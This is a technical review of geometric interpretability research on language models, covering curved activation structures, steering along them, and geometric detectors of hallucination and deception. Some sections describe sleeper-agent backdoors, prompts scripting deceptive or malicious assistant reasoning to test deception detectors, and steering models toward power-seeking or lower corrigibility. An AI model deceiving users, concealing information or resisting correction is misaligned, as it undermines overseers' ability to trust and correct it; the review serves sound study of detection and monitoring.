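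One boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so later layers could not distinguish the two from that head's output alone. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve in a plane, with the numbers of characters left about evenly spaced along it. Removing this plane from the activations again hurt the prediction of line breaks specifically. In the aluminum example, replacing the vector for the number of characters left with the vector for another number changed the prediction.

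Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the average vectors identified line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many attention heads together produce the curve for the character count. In the first layer, the output of each important head lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs curves. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends mostly to the last newline, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is a rough token count multiplied by the average token length of about four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predicted the character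 count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

This account suggested that diverting the counting heads' attention would cause errors. Some of these heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's line-break prediction. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. Those that disrupted the prediction substantially were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and the size of the disruption correlated with how much a string diverted the heads' attention.

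### What geometry added to the circuit

Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They had not separated position from line width, and did not expect the width to be represented only at newlines. The crosscoder did not need labels for these quantities, and the attribution graph showed which of its entries affected the prediction. The circuit analysis therefore led them to choose "character count" as the variable for the curve, though they still had to work out what the entries meant by testing them on texts with known line widths.

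The circuit is simpler to describe geometrically, because one rotation replaces a long list of interactions between position entries and width entries. The rotation also explains how a head can work for any line width. After finding one boundary head, the researchers also correctly predicted that there would be others, because a single head could not produce the curvature in the output.

Gurnee and colleagues describe only part of the task geometrically. They analyzed the choice of the next word using dictionary entries alone, and they do not explain how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. They describe their search for curves as an existence proof rather than a general method, since it requires a known variable with ordered values. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the interventions on it, but the study includes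 attribution graphs for a line-breaking prompt in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Llama's estimates of a mean and a spread

Curves also appear when a model has to infer a quantity that no single token specifies. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Llama's tokeniser has one token for every number from 0 to 999, so they could compare the model's probabilities for the next number with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two were close. Sarfati and colleagues call the model's current estimate its belief or posterior.

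The average activations for nine means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 gave another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Linear probes could tell the nine means apart with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs farther along the curve, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

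Sarfati and colleagues also raised the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. Llama's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its estimate of the spread first rose and took about 300 more numbers to return to 100. An observer who assumed the distribution never changed would have adjusted far more slowly, because the average of all the numbers would still be only about 336 after 100 new ones.

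The researchers tested steering by moving activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. Along a straight path, the distribution was much too wide when it was centred on 500. Following the fitted curve moved the mean to 500 and kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. A third method, which used the probes to choose the direction at each point, also kept the spread stable, but mainly for means between 300 and 500.

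The widening is not an inevitable result of taking a straight path. Apart from a constant, the logits of a normal distribution are −(x − mean)² / (2 × 100²), and averaging them for means of 300 and 700 gives

−(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

The constant −2 has no effect after softmax, so the result is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. If Llama's last-layer vectors produced perfect normal distributions through U alone, the straight path would work. It fails, so the real activations must depart from this ideal, perhaps because of the final normalisation or because the logits do not follow the normal curve far from the mean.

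An independent reproduction found the same curves and the same advantage for steering along them. Even with the original code, it could not match the published figures for how well probes at intermediate means can be interpolated from their neighbours. A reported drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer disappeared when the probes were trained with a different optimiser, so it may come from the fitting method.

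Sarfati and colleagues did not look for the heads or MLP blocks that produce the curves, and they list this as a limitation. Their steering results are evidence that position along the curve affects the output, but they do not show how Llama computes the mean, or whether any later component relies on the curve's shape the way Haiku's boundary heads do.

### Steering around the week instead of across it

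In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured the advantage of following a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the output probabilities, which form a ring for weekdays because the model also gives some probability to the days next to its answer.

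A straight path can fail because it cuts across the curve. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where the code barely distinguishes one day from another. A path around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, describes the same contrast in Llama in its post *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. Following the curve from Monday to Friday moved probability through the days in between, while the straight path made non-weekday tokens likely.

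Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. For two sets of probabilities p and q, their distance is

d = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when p and q are identical. They added up this distance along each steering path, so a lower total means that the outputs look more like those the model produces without steering:

| Task | Straight path | Along the curve | Ratio |
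|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The totals were 2.8 times lower on average when steering followed the curve. This gain is large and consistent, but the curve used more information: it passes through the average activations for every intermediate answer, while the straight path uses only its endpoints. Steering from Monday to Thursday in three straight segments, through the Tuesday and Wednesday averages, would also produce those days in order. Comparing this route with the smooth curve would show how much of the gain comes from curvature between neighbouring values.

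Better steering also does not prove that the model uses the curve. The straight path takes activations into regions they rarely reach in normal use, and later layers might handle these badly whatever shape the usual activations form. To address this, Wurgaft and colleagues reversed the test. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without constraining the search to follow the activation curve.

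The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more closely than straight paths did. Their fit scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.77 for weekdays (0.42 for straight paths), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24). This makes it less likely that the curve is an artefact of averaging. However, the search could use only 32 principal directions from the space in which the researchers had fitted the curve, and the score ignored directions in which the curve hardly extends. Activations elsewhere might have produced the same outputs without tracing the same shape.

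Wurgaft and colleagues also steered on two-dimensional surfaces, using word grids like the one Gemma learned from a random walk in Hosseini and colleagues' study. Moving along one coordinate of a 5-by-5 grid changed the predicted row while the column stayed nearly the same, and moving along the other changed the column. The words had no such arrangement before the prompt, so the curved surface cannot simply reflect which words occur together in the training data.

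In all these tasks, the researchers knew the order of the values beforehand and could read the concept directly from the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a method that finds the order itself would be much more widely useful. They also note that all their interventions target the output directly, not an intermediate variable like the number of characters left in a line. It is not yet known whether refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) has a comparable curve.

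### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply curved steering to traits with no obvious order of values. The usual linear method takes the average activation with a trait, subtracts the average without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. Curveball instead uses kernel PCA, which here finds the main directions of variation among products of activation entries as well as the entries themselves. It works in four steps:

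1. Convert the current activation to about 20 kernel PCA coordinates.
2. Move it in a straight line, in the direction from the average without the trait to the average with it.
3. Convert the result back to an ordinary activation.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates missed.

Because the conversion is nonlinear, the straight line in step 2 becomes a curve in the original space, and the same setting can shift different activations by different amounts.

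Raval and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), they measured the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For four traits of style, another language model scored the responses, and the table shows the increase in points out of 100:

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
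|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

In the table, Curveball had a larger effect than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, a smaller effect in five, and tied in one, which is more mixed than the abstract's description of it as consistently better. In Llama, each method had the larger effect in four comparisons, and linear steering raised the rudeness score more than three times as much as Curveball did. Curveball's clearest advantage was in the behaviours with multiple-choice answers, where it had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons.

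Raval and colleagues' measure of curvature does not establish their claim that the gains come from curved activation spaces. They trained autoencoders that compress each activation into a short code, then divided the shortest distance between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their codes. They treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat space, but a flat space can also produce such ratios because the two distances are in different units. If the decoder multiplied every code by 10, the surface would be flat and every ratio would be 10. If it stretched one direction more than another, the ratios would vary between pairs of points even though the surface was still flat.

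An experiment with artificial data has a similar difficulty. The researchers placed two groups of points on spheres and found that when the spheres were strongly curved, linear steering moved points far from the data, while Curveball kept them close. For these data, step 3 of Curveball returns a weighted average of the original points, so its output cannot be far outside them, apart from the small correction in step 4. The more curved spheres were also smaller (the radius went from 100 down to 0.5 before the points were mapped into 512 dimensions), but the range of steering strengths stayed the same. A straight step is therefore more likely to overshoot on a small sphere, and limiting its length might remove much of the difference between the two methods.

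Curveball's advantage over linear steering on real activations may come from adapting the direction and size of each shift rather than from following a smooth curve. When Raval and colleagues divided Llama's activations for corrigibility into clusters, the best linear steering direction differed from cluster to cluster. Curveball can adapt to these differences, while a single vector shifts every activation in the same direction. They also measured the correlation between the size of Curveball's shift and the activation's distance from its paired target. It was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the three concepts on which Curveball most clearly beat linear steering in Llama, and at most 0.14 for the other five. Comparing Curveball with a separate straight vector for each cluster, with its length adjusted to the distance from the target, would test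 whether the curve itself adds anything.

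## Geometry as a detector of wrong answers and deception

A detector has to flag wrong or deceptive answers by reading, but not changing, the activations the model computed while writing them. A geometric score is useful for this only if it predicts these answers better than simpler alternatives, such as the probability the model gave to its own words, the length of the answer, or a linear probe.

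Geometric scores often beat chance in tests from 2025 and 2026. But answer length could explain much of their success, and the evidence that they detect deception is weak. Most of these tests report the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Measures of spread and dimension

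The scores used for detection mostly describe how widely a set of vectors spreads out, not how sharply a path bends. Suppose PCA finds variances of 4, 1 and 1 along three directions. The participation ratio is then (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Matrix entropy first divides each variance by the total, which gives shares q of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6:

matrix entropy = −Σ q log q = 0.87

The entropy is the same as it would be for between two and three directions with equal variance. Adding a fourth direction with a variance of 0.01 would hardly change either measure, although the vectors would then strictly span four dimensions.

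Local intrinsic dimension counts only the directions in which points spread within a small neighbourhood. Points around a circle have a local dimension of 1, because each point's neighbours lie along a curve. Their participation ratio is 2, because the whole circle spans a plane. Yin and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimension in 2024 to judge whether an answer is truthful. *Less is More* (2025) applies it to training, for example to detect when a model starts to overfit.

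EigenScore, from a 2024 method called INSIDE, compares several answers to the same question. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, had the model write K = 10 answers and took the final-layer vector of each answer's last token. With X for the matrix of these vectors after subtracting their mean, D for the number of entries in each vector and I for the identity matrix,

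EigenScore = log det(XXᵀ/D + αI), with α = 0.001

The score is high when the answers scatter. It detects errors only if a model's wrong answers vary, so a model that repeats the same misconception ten times will look reliable.

All these measures depend on how many vectors go into them. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio. For P independent vectors of similar length, with every entry recorded,

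1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/P + 1 / true ratio

If the true ratio is 50, the ratio measured from 20 vectors is about 14, and from 200 vectors it is about 40. A longer answer can therefore look higher-dimensional even if nothing else differs. Tokens in one answer are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

Chun and colleagues also provide a corrected estimator of the participation ratio, which leaves out the products that count the same vector twice. In Llama 3, the corrected estimates stayed nearly constant when the researchers used only some of their 483 sentences per language, while the ordinary participation ratio fell.

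| Measure | What it assumes | Effect of sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | Directions with more variance matter more | Too low with few vectors |
| Matrix entropy | The same | At most log m for m vectors, so longer texts can score higher |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Points lie densely on a smooth surface, with little noise | With few points, the nearest neighbours are far away, where the surface may have bent |
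| EigenScore | Correct answers agree and wrong ones scatter | Scores are comparable only for the same number of answers |

The last entry follows from the formula. Ten identical answers make XXᵀ zero, so the score is 10 × log 0.001, or about −69. Five identical answers give about −35, although those answers are just as consistent.

TwoNN, a popular estimator of local dimension, uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and random noise moves those neighbours in every direction. When Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on noisy artificial data, it greatly overestimated the true dimension.

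### How much answer length explains

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several detectors with answer length on about 11,600 questions from three datasets. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote the answers, and GPT-4o mini judged whether they were correct. The table shows the average AUROC over the datasets when the prompts included five worked examples:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
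| Perplexity (based on token probabilities) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of ten answers over different meanings) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank (closely related to matrix entropy) | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

Effective rank performs almost the same as the length of a single answer. EigenScore does slightly better than average length in Llama and slightly worse in Mistral. Semantic entropy, which does not use the activations, outperforms EigenScore in both models.

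EigenScore also correlates with answer length at 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral, so it may detect errors mainly because wrong answers tend to be longer. The study compares the detectors one at a time, but a regression that included both length and EigenScore would show whether EigenScore helps predict errors after accounting for length.

Earlier results looked better partly because of how researchers labeled wrong answers. Many used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted low overlap as an error. A long correct answer shares only a small proportion of its words with a short reference, so it may be labeled wrong. A score that rises with answer length then appears to detect an error, even though the answer is correct.

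For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.87 with ROUGE labels but 0.67 with GPT-4o mini's, using prompts without worked examples. On 200 answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators much more than ROUGE did, but the researchers had deliberately included many answers on which GPT-4o mini and ROUGE disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

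Answer length does not explain the success of every detector. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported claims) in 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of answers and 85 per cent of the longest fifth. Yet the detectors it tested did not depend consistently on length.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a useful way to test whether a detector is simply separating long answers from short ones. It divides answers into four groups by length and evaluates a hidden-state detector within each group. The AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so answer length alone does not explain the detector's performance. The AUROC was 0.865 for the longest tenth of answers, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on only 31 answers.

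*The First Token Knows* (2026) instead uses partial correlations to test a confidence score that depends only on the model's token probabilities. On one dataset, the score's correlation with length almost disappeared after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct. On another, it weakened only slightly in two of three models, for example from −0.23 to −0.18 in Llama. EigenScore's correlations with length are much higher and should be checked the same way.

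### Predicting a mistake before the answer is finished

In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) measured token paths in solutions to 86 mathematics problems by three Qwen2.5 models. They counted the principal directions needed to reach a fixed share of a path's variance. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, for example, two directions are needed to reach 80 per cent and three to reach 90.

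This count separated hard problems from easy ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. But a path through n points can span at most n − 1 dimensions, and harder problems usually need longer solutions, so solution length probably explains some of the result.

Difficulty does seem to affect the path in other ways. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* still found a relation between difficulty and the path after correcting for length. This relation differed most clearly between reasoning-trained and ordinary models in competitive programming, where the reasoning models took more direct paths on harder problems. The difference was weaker in mathematics and logic.

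Masoomi and colleagues also used the first 20 per cent of a solution's tokens to predict whether it would be correct, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.88. The prediction carried over to questions left out of training. But the 20 per cent cutoff depends on the length of the finished solution. It falls at token 40 in a 200-token solution and at token 200 in a 1,000-token one, so the features may reveal the final length. Using the first 50 tokens of every solution would remove this leak, and would also be possible while the model is still writing.

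The difficulty of the question is another easily obtained signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states predict correctness early in the reasoning, before the model has stated an answer. Once the baseline included difficulty, hidden states added little when the study compared answers to different questions. They could still be used to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. Geometric scores should be tested the same way, since a score that only tracks difficulty can't help choose between several attempts at the same question.

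### One score, several kinds of error

Even when a score detects errors, it may respond to something other than falsehood. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, changed one property of an answer at a time. Llama 3.1 8B read prepared answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list. The researchers calculated matrix entropy and the hidden score, which comes from the 2024 method LLM-Check. For m tokens, the hidden score is

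hidden score = (1/m) Σ log λ

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between all pairs of token vectors. They resemble the variances from PCA, but Yeats and colleagues did not subtract the average vector first. The logarithm gives small eigenvalues a large influence, so the score can drop sharply if two vectors are nearly identical. The score also depends on scale. Doubling every vector raises it by log 4, or about 1.39, but does not change matrix entropy.

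The table shows the AUROC for the strongest version of each change, with all three kinds of question combined:

| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| A hedging word, such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| An answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| The answer repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 |

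Each value is for the layer that worked best on the same data, so values on new data would probably be lower. An AUROC of 0.03 means that nearly every repeated answer scored lower than the correct ones, so the measure does respond to repeated answers.

Yeats and colleagues conclude that the scores respond to different kinds of hallucination. Length is a simpler explanation for the last two rows, where answers are repeated or cut short. Matrix entropy can rise when the total is spread across more vectors. The hidden score can fall as a text gets longer, because each new vector adds less volume when many similar ones are already there. Length doesn't explain the whole table, since adding a hedging word also makes the answer longer but tends to raise the hidden score.

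The values for wrong numbers are low partly because they combine different kinds of question. For multiplication alone, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92. To see how combining questions can lower the AUROC, suppose correct answers score 1 in mathematics and 11 in history, and wrong answers score 2 and 12. The score separates correct from wrong answers perfectly within each subject, but a correct history answer scores higher than a wrong mathematics answer, so the combined AUROC is 0.75.

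Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with six altered copies, made by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5. They subtracted the copies' average score from the answer's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. This raised the AUROC of both measures to 0.96, even for the smallest errors.

The correction works well here, but it requires six more runs of the model and a way to find the exact words to alter, which is harder for a paragraph than for a number. It also changes the score into a measure of whether the stated number fits the model better than the neighbouring numbers do. The model's probabilities for the seven numbers might measure that equally well.

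### Where the vectors lie

A linear probe classifies a vector by its position, which mostly doesn't affect measures of spread. Shifting all of an answer's vectors by the same amount leaves their variances unchanged but can reverse the probe's classification.

Aiersilan compared probes with EigenScore in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on four datasets. The linear probes had an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000, and EigenScore had 0.433 to 0.529. The datasets supplied both a correct and a wrong answer to each question. The probes were applied to the supplied answer, while EigenScore was computed from ten new answers that the model generated from the question alone, so its score could not depend on which supplied answer was being judged. Aiersilan points this out and does not treat the result as a failure of sampling methods in general.

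The probes may also work less well than their results suggest. They did best on the two datasets with artificial wrong answers. One of these was HaluEval, where GPT-style models wrote the hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* finds that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer, so a probe could do well there partly by recognising length or style.

Probe performance can also vary greatly between datasets. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tested probes for detecting statements that the source text didn't support. Their F1 scores account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In Gemma-2-9B, the best score was 0.98 on news summaries but about 0.70 on a set of artificial contradictions.

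*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) suggests that position explains most of what such detectors find. In eleven models, the information about correctness lay in a subspace of two to eight dimensions, and comparing an activation with the average for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones was enough to detect errors. Three of the seven features that Masoomi and colleagues used are also positions: the first vector, the last vector and the average. Their success is therefore not good evidence that the shape of the path matters. The same applies to any classifier that combines shape and position, unless the researchers also report the result without the positions.

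Some geometric methods have reportedly outperformed probes. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) averages the final-layer vectors within each step of a written solution and looks for the first wrong step. In its example, activations move away from the region of correct steps at the first error, then partly return. The method outperformed detectors based on entropy, attention and probes on several benchmarks. But it measures movement within directions chosen to separate correct steps from errors, so it benefits from labelled examples much as a probe does.

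In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) also used labelled data. They estimated each prompt's intrinsic dimension at every layer and trained a linear probe on these values to recognise malicious prompts. The probe was 90 to 95 per cent accurate and outperformed Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two widely used safety filters.

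However, intrinsic dimension correlated strongly with average surprisal and rose when the researchers shuffled the tokens. The intrinsic-dimension probe might therefore be detecting unusual wording instead of malicious intent. Viswanathan and colleagues compared this probe with one trained on the model's next-token entropy at each layer, and describe the two as competitive and complementary. Testing the intrinsic-dimension probe on harmless prompts with equally unusual wording would show how much its output depends on intent.

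### A different approach to deception

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models with a behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. Linear probes detected the behaviour with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers warned that the signal might be so clear only because they had planted the behaviour.

Manson (2025) takes up this warning in *Curved Inference II*, arguing that naturally arising deception is unlikely to be so easy to separate with a straight boundary. But he argues that it should require more complicated processing, which should leave a geometric trace even if a model has learned to hide the simpler signs.

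Manson tested this with the same small Gemma and LLaMA models as in his first study. Each prompt contains a made-up assistant message, with private "Thought:" lines and a visible statement, followed by a user question about whether the assistant's earlier recommendation should be disclosed. The thoughts follow one of five strategies: honest, strategic, persuasive, deceptive or malicious. Each model wrote 100 answers per strategy, 500 in total.

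Three other language models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini) labelled the answers. They rated each answer's transparency as high, medium or low, and classified the answer as explanatory, evasive or manipulative. They often disagreed about transparency, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 for Gemma's answers and 0.36 for LLaMA's (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

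Manson ran no linear probes on these answers, so the experiment can't show that geometry works where probes fail, which is the main reason he gives for using geometry.

It is also hard to call the answers naturally deceptive, because the supplied thoughts tell the model which strategy to follow. Under the honest prompt, which was supposed to encourage disclosure, 60 of the 63 Gemma answers with unanimous labels were evasive and low in transparency. Manson nevertheless takes the high agreement among the labelling models as a sign that the prompts worked.

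### What surface area adds up

Manson's new measure, which he calls semantic surface area, adds the step length S and curvature κ at every step of the layer paths:

A′ = Σ (S + γκ)

He measures both with UᵀU and records the residual stream after each attention block and each MLP block, which doubles the number of steps. He sets γ to 1, which he says weights the two parts equally.

Because κ has units of one over length, the actual weights of distance and curvature depend on the scale of the activations. For two equal steps with a right angle between them, κ is 2.83 divided by the step length. If the steps have length 1, the sum S + κ is 3.83, and curvature accounts for 74 per cent of it. At length 10 the sum is 10.28, with 3 per cent from curvature, and at length 100 curvature contributes almost nothing. The same γ can therefore make A′, which is not an area, mostly a measure of curvature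 in one model and mostly of distance in another.

A′ also grows with the number of tokens, since each token adds steps. In LLaMA, a 100-token answer has 5,600 steps and a 50-token answer has 2,800. Manson matched the vocabulary and length of the prompts, but this doesn't control the length of the answers. He writes in his limitations section that he normalised A′ by answer length, but neither of his formulas for the sum divides by it.

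Manson's reported correlations suggest that A′ depends on answer length. Total step length and total curvature each correlate with A′ at above 0.99, so they must correlate with each other at 0.96 or more. In his first study, however, average step length and average κ were negatively correlated. Answer length could explain the difference, because more tokens increase both totals even if longer steps tend to have lower κ. If he did normalise A′ for length, something else must make the two totals rise together.

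### More open answers have the larger surface

In LLaMA, A′ differed between the transparency labels for all five prompts, with p-values of 0.0005 or less on the full data. These differences would remain significant after correction for the 20 main tests. The table shows the average A′ for answers with unanimous labels, with the number of answers in brackets. Manson does not list averages for the persuasive prompt.

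| Prompt | Low transparency | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,418 (21) | 3,056 (4) | 2,490 (9) |
| Strategic | 1,269 (33) | 5,299 (2) | 2,235 (4) |
| Deceptive | 1,276 (40) | 2,971 (5) | 2,396 (2) |
| Malicious | 1,220 (39) | 4,228 (2) | 2,400 (9) |

The answers that concealed the recommendation had the smallest surface area, the opposite of what we would expect if deception required more geometric work. Manson similarly reports that explanatory answers had more surface area than evasive ones, but treats this as support for a general link between geometry and sophisticated reasoning.

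Differences in answer length could easily produce this pattern. An assistant that admits its earlier recommendation has to state it and perhaps explain why it changed its mind, while an evasive one can stop after a sentence. If open answers were about twice as long as evasive ones, A′ would be about twice as high even with no other difference in processing.

The wording of the "Thought:" lines can't directly explain the differences within a row of the table, because all the answers in a row follow the same prompt. Across rows, low-transparency answers had the highest average A′ under the honest prompt and the lowest under the malicious one, so their surface area shows no sign of increasing when the supplied thoughts are more deceptive.

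The effect sizes also call for caution. For the persuasive prompt in LLaMA, Manson reports a difference of 4.15 standard deviations between answer types, but the p-value is 0.027, which is high for such a large difference. With 31 answers in total, this suggests that one type had only about two answers.

For the honest prompt, he reports an η² (the proportion of variation the labels account for) of 0.58 on all 100 answers. But his formula converts the p-value of 0.0005 for transparency to an η² of about 0.14. The 0.58 matches the value he reports for the 34 unanimous answers, so it may be in the wrong table.

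### Whether cleaner labels strengthen the case

Manson's main argument for a real signal is that better labels should make it clearer, whereas they should make a measurement artefact disappear. When he kept only the answers with unanimous labels (201 of LLaMA's 500 and 293 of Gemma's), the p-value for transparency under Gemma's honest prompt fell from 0.555 to 0.048.

The idea behind this is sound, because wrong labels can hide a real relation. Suppose two equally large groups of answers differ by 10 points on average, but one label in five is wrong. Each labelled group then contains 20 per cent of the other group's answers, and the measured difference shrinks to 6 points. Better labels would restore it.

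But the same reasoning applies to answer length. If evasive answers are shorter, removing wrong labels will also make the difference in length clearer, and with it the difference in A′. A stronger relation is evidence that A′ is connected with something the labels capture, which need not be deceptive reasoning. Unanimous labels also favour the clearest cases, as Manson acknowledges, so the detector may do worse on ambiguous answers, where people would most need it.

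The p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence because it comes from comparing 60 low-transparency answers with only three of medium transparency. If one of those three had ranked one place lower, the p-value would have been about 0.052. The test for answer type gives exactly the same value, presumably because it separates the same three answers, so it is not a second confirmation.

The relation did not strengthen consistently across the other Gemma prompts. The p-value for answer type fell from 0.006 to 0.003 for the strategic prompt but rose from 0.25 to 0.79 for the malicious prompt. The labels for the persuasive and deceptive prompts no longer varied enough to test. Manson describes the relation in LLaMA, which was already strong, as maintained.

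Manson could test the role of length with the answers he already has, by predicting the labels from the number of tokens and then checking whether adding A′ improves the prediction. He could also use the same activations to test his argument about probes, by training a linear probe on the answers to four of the prompts and checking whether its straight boundary fails on the fifth, as he expects.

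## What evidence a mechanistic claim needs

Even an accurate measurement of curvature can't show which concept a path represents. Rotating a whole path changes its directions but not its lengths or angles, so its curvature stays the same. Models tend to represent different concepts in different directions, so two paths with the same curvature may involve unrelated concepts.

### Two unrelated paths with the same curvature

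Suppose activations have three coordinates, and a linear probe for threats reads only the first. Its readout direction is w = (1, 0, 0), and its reading for an activation x is w · x. Here are two paths:

| Path | Points | Turning angle | κ | Probe readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) | 90° | 2.83 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) | 90° | 2.83 | 0, 0, 0 |

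Path A moves along the threat direction, and path B never does. But rotating the first axis onto the third maps path A exactly onto path B, so no measure based only on lengths and angles can distinguish them. The length-to-chord ratio, the participation ratio and matrix entropy cannot distinguish them either.

Even with the logit-based inner product UᵀU, curvature doesn't show which tokens' logits changed, because the inner product gives every token the same weight. A path that raises the logit of "yes" and then of "perhaps" has the same curvature as one that raises "no" and then "perhaps" by the same amounts. Without labelled examples, curvature may still point to an unusual place in a text, but finding out what is unusual there requires other evidence.

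Random rotation of the residual stream is a common null baseline, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends it among several baselines that take little compute. It is suitable for testing a claim about a particular direction, but not a claim about curvature, because rotating a path does not change its Euclidean curvature.

### From a reliable number to a mechanism

The table lists the evidence that a mechanistic claim needs, starting with checks on the measurement and ending with tests of the network. A later result is hard to interpret if an earlier check fails.

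| Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A stated path, formula, inner product and units | Differences that come only from step length, or from comparing different kinds of path |
| Similar results across seeds, nearby layers and estimators | An accident of one training run, layer or formula |
| Null baselines | Values that unrelated vectors or an untrained network would also produce |
| Prompts that cross the concept with its confounds | Effects of style, word frequency or length |
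| Better predictions than simple measures give, on held-out data | Relations that a simpler measure already captures, or that exist only in the original sample |
| Correction for all the tests performed | Chance results from a wide search |
| An intervention with matched controls | By-products that have no effect on the output |
| The components that write and read the structure | Other properties that the intervention changed at the same time |

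The line-breaking study of Claude 3.5 Haiku meets most of these requirements, including the last.

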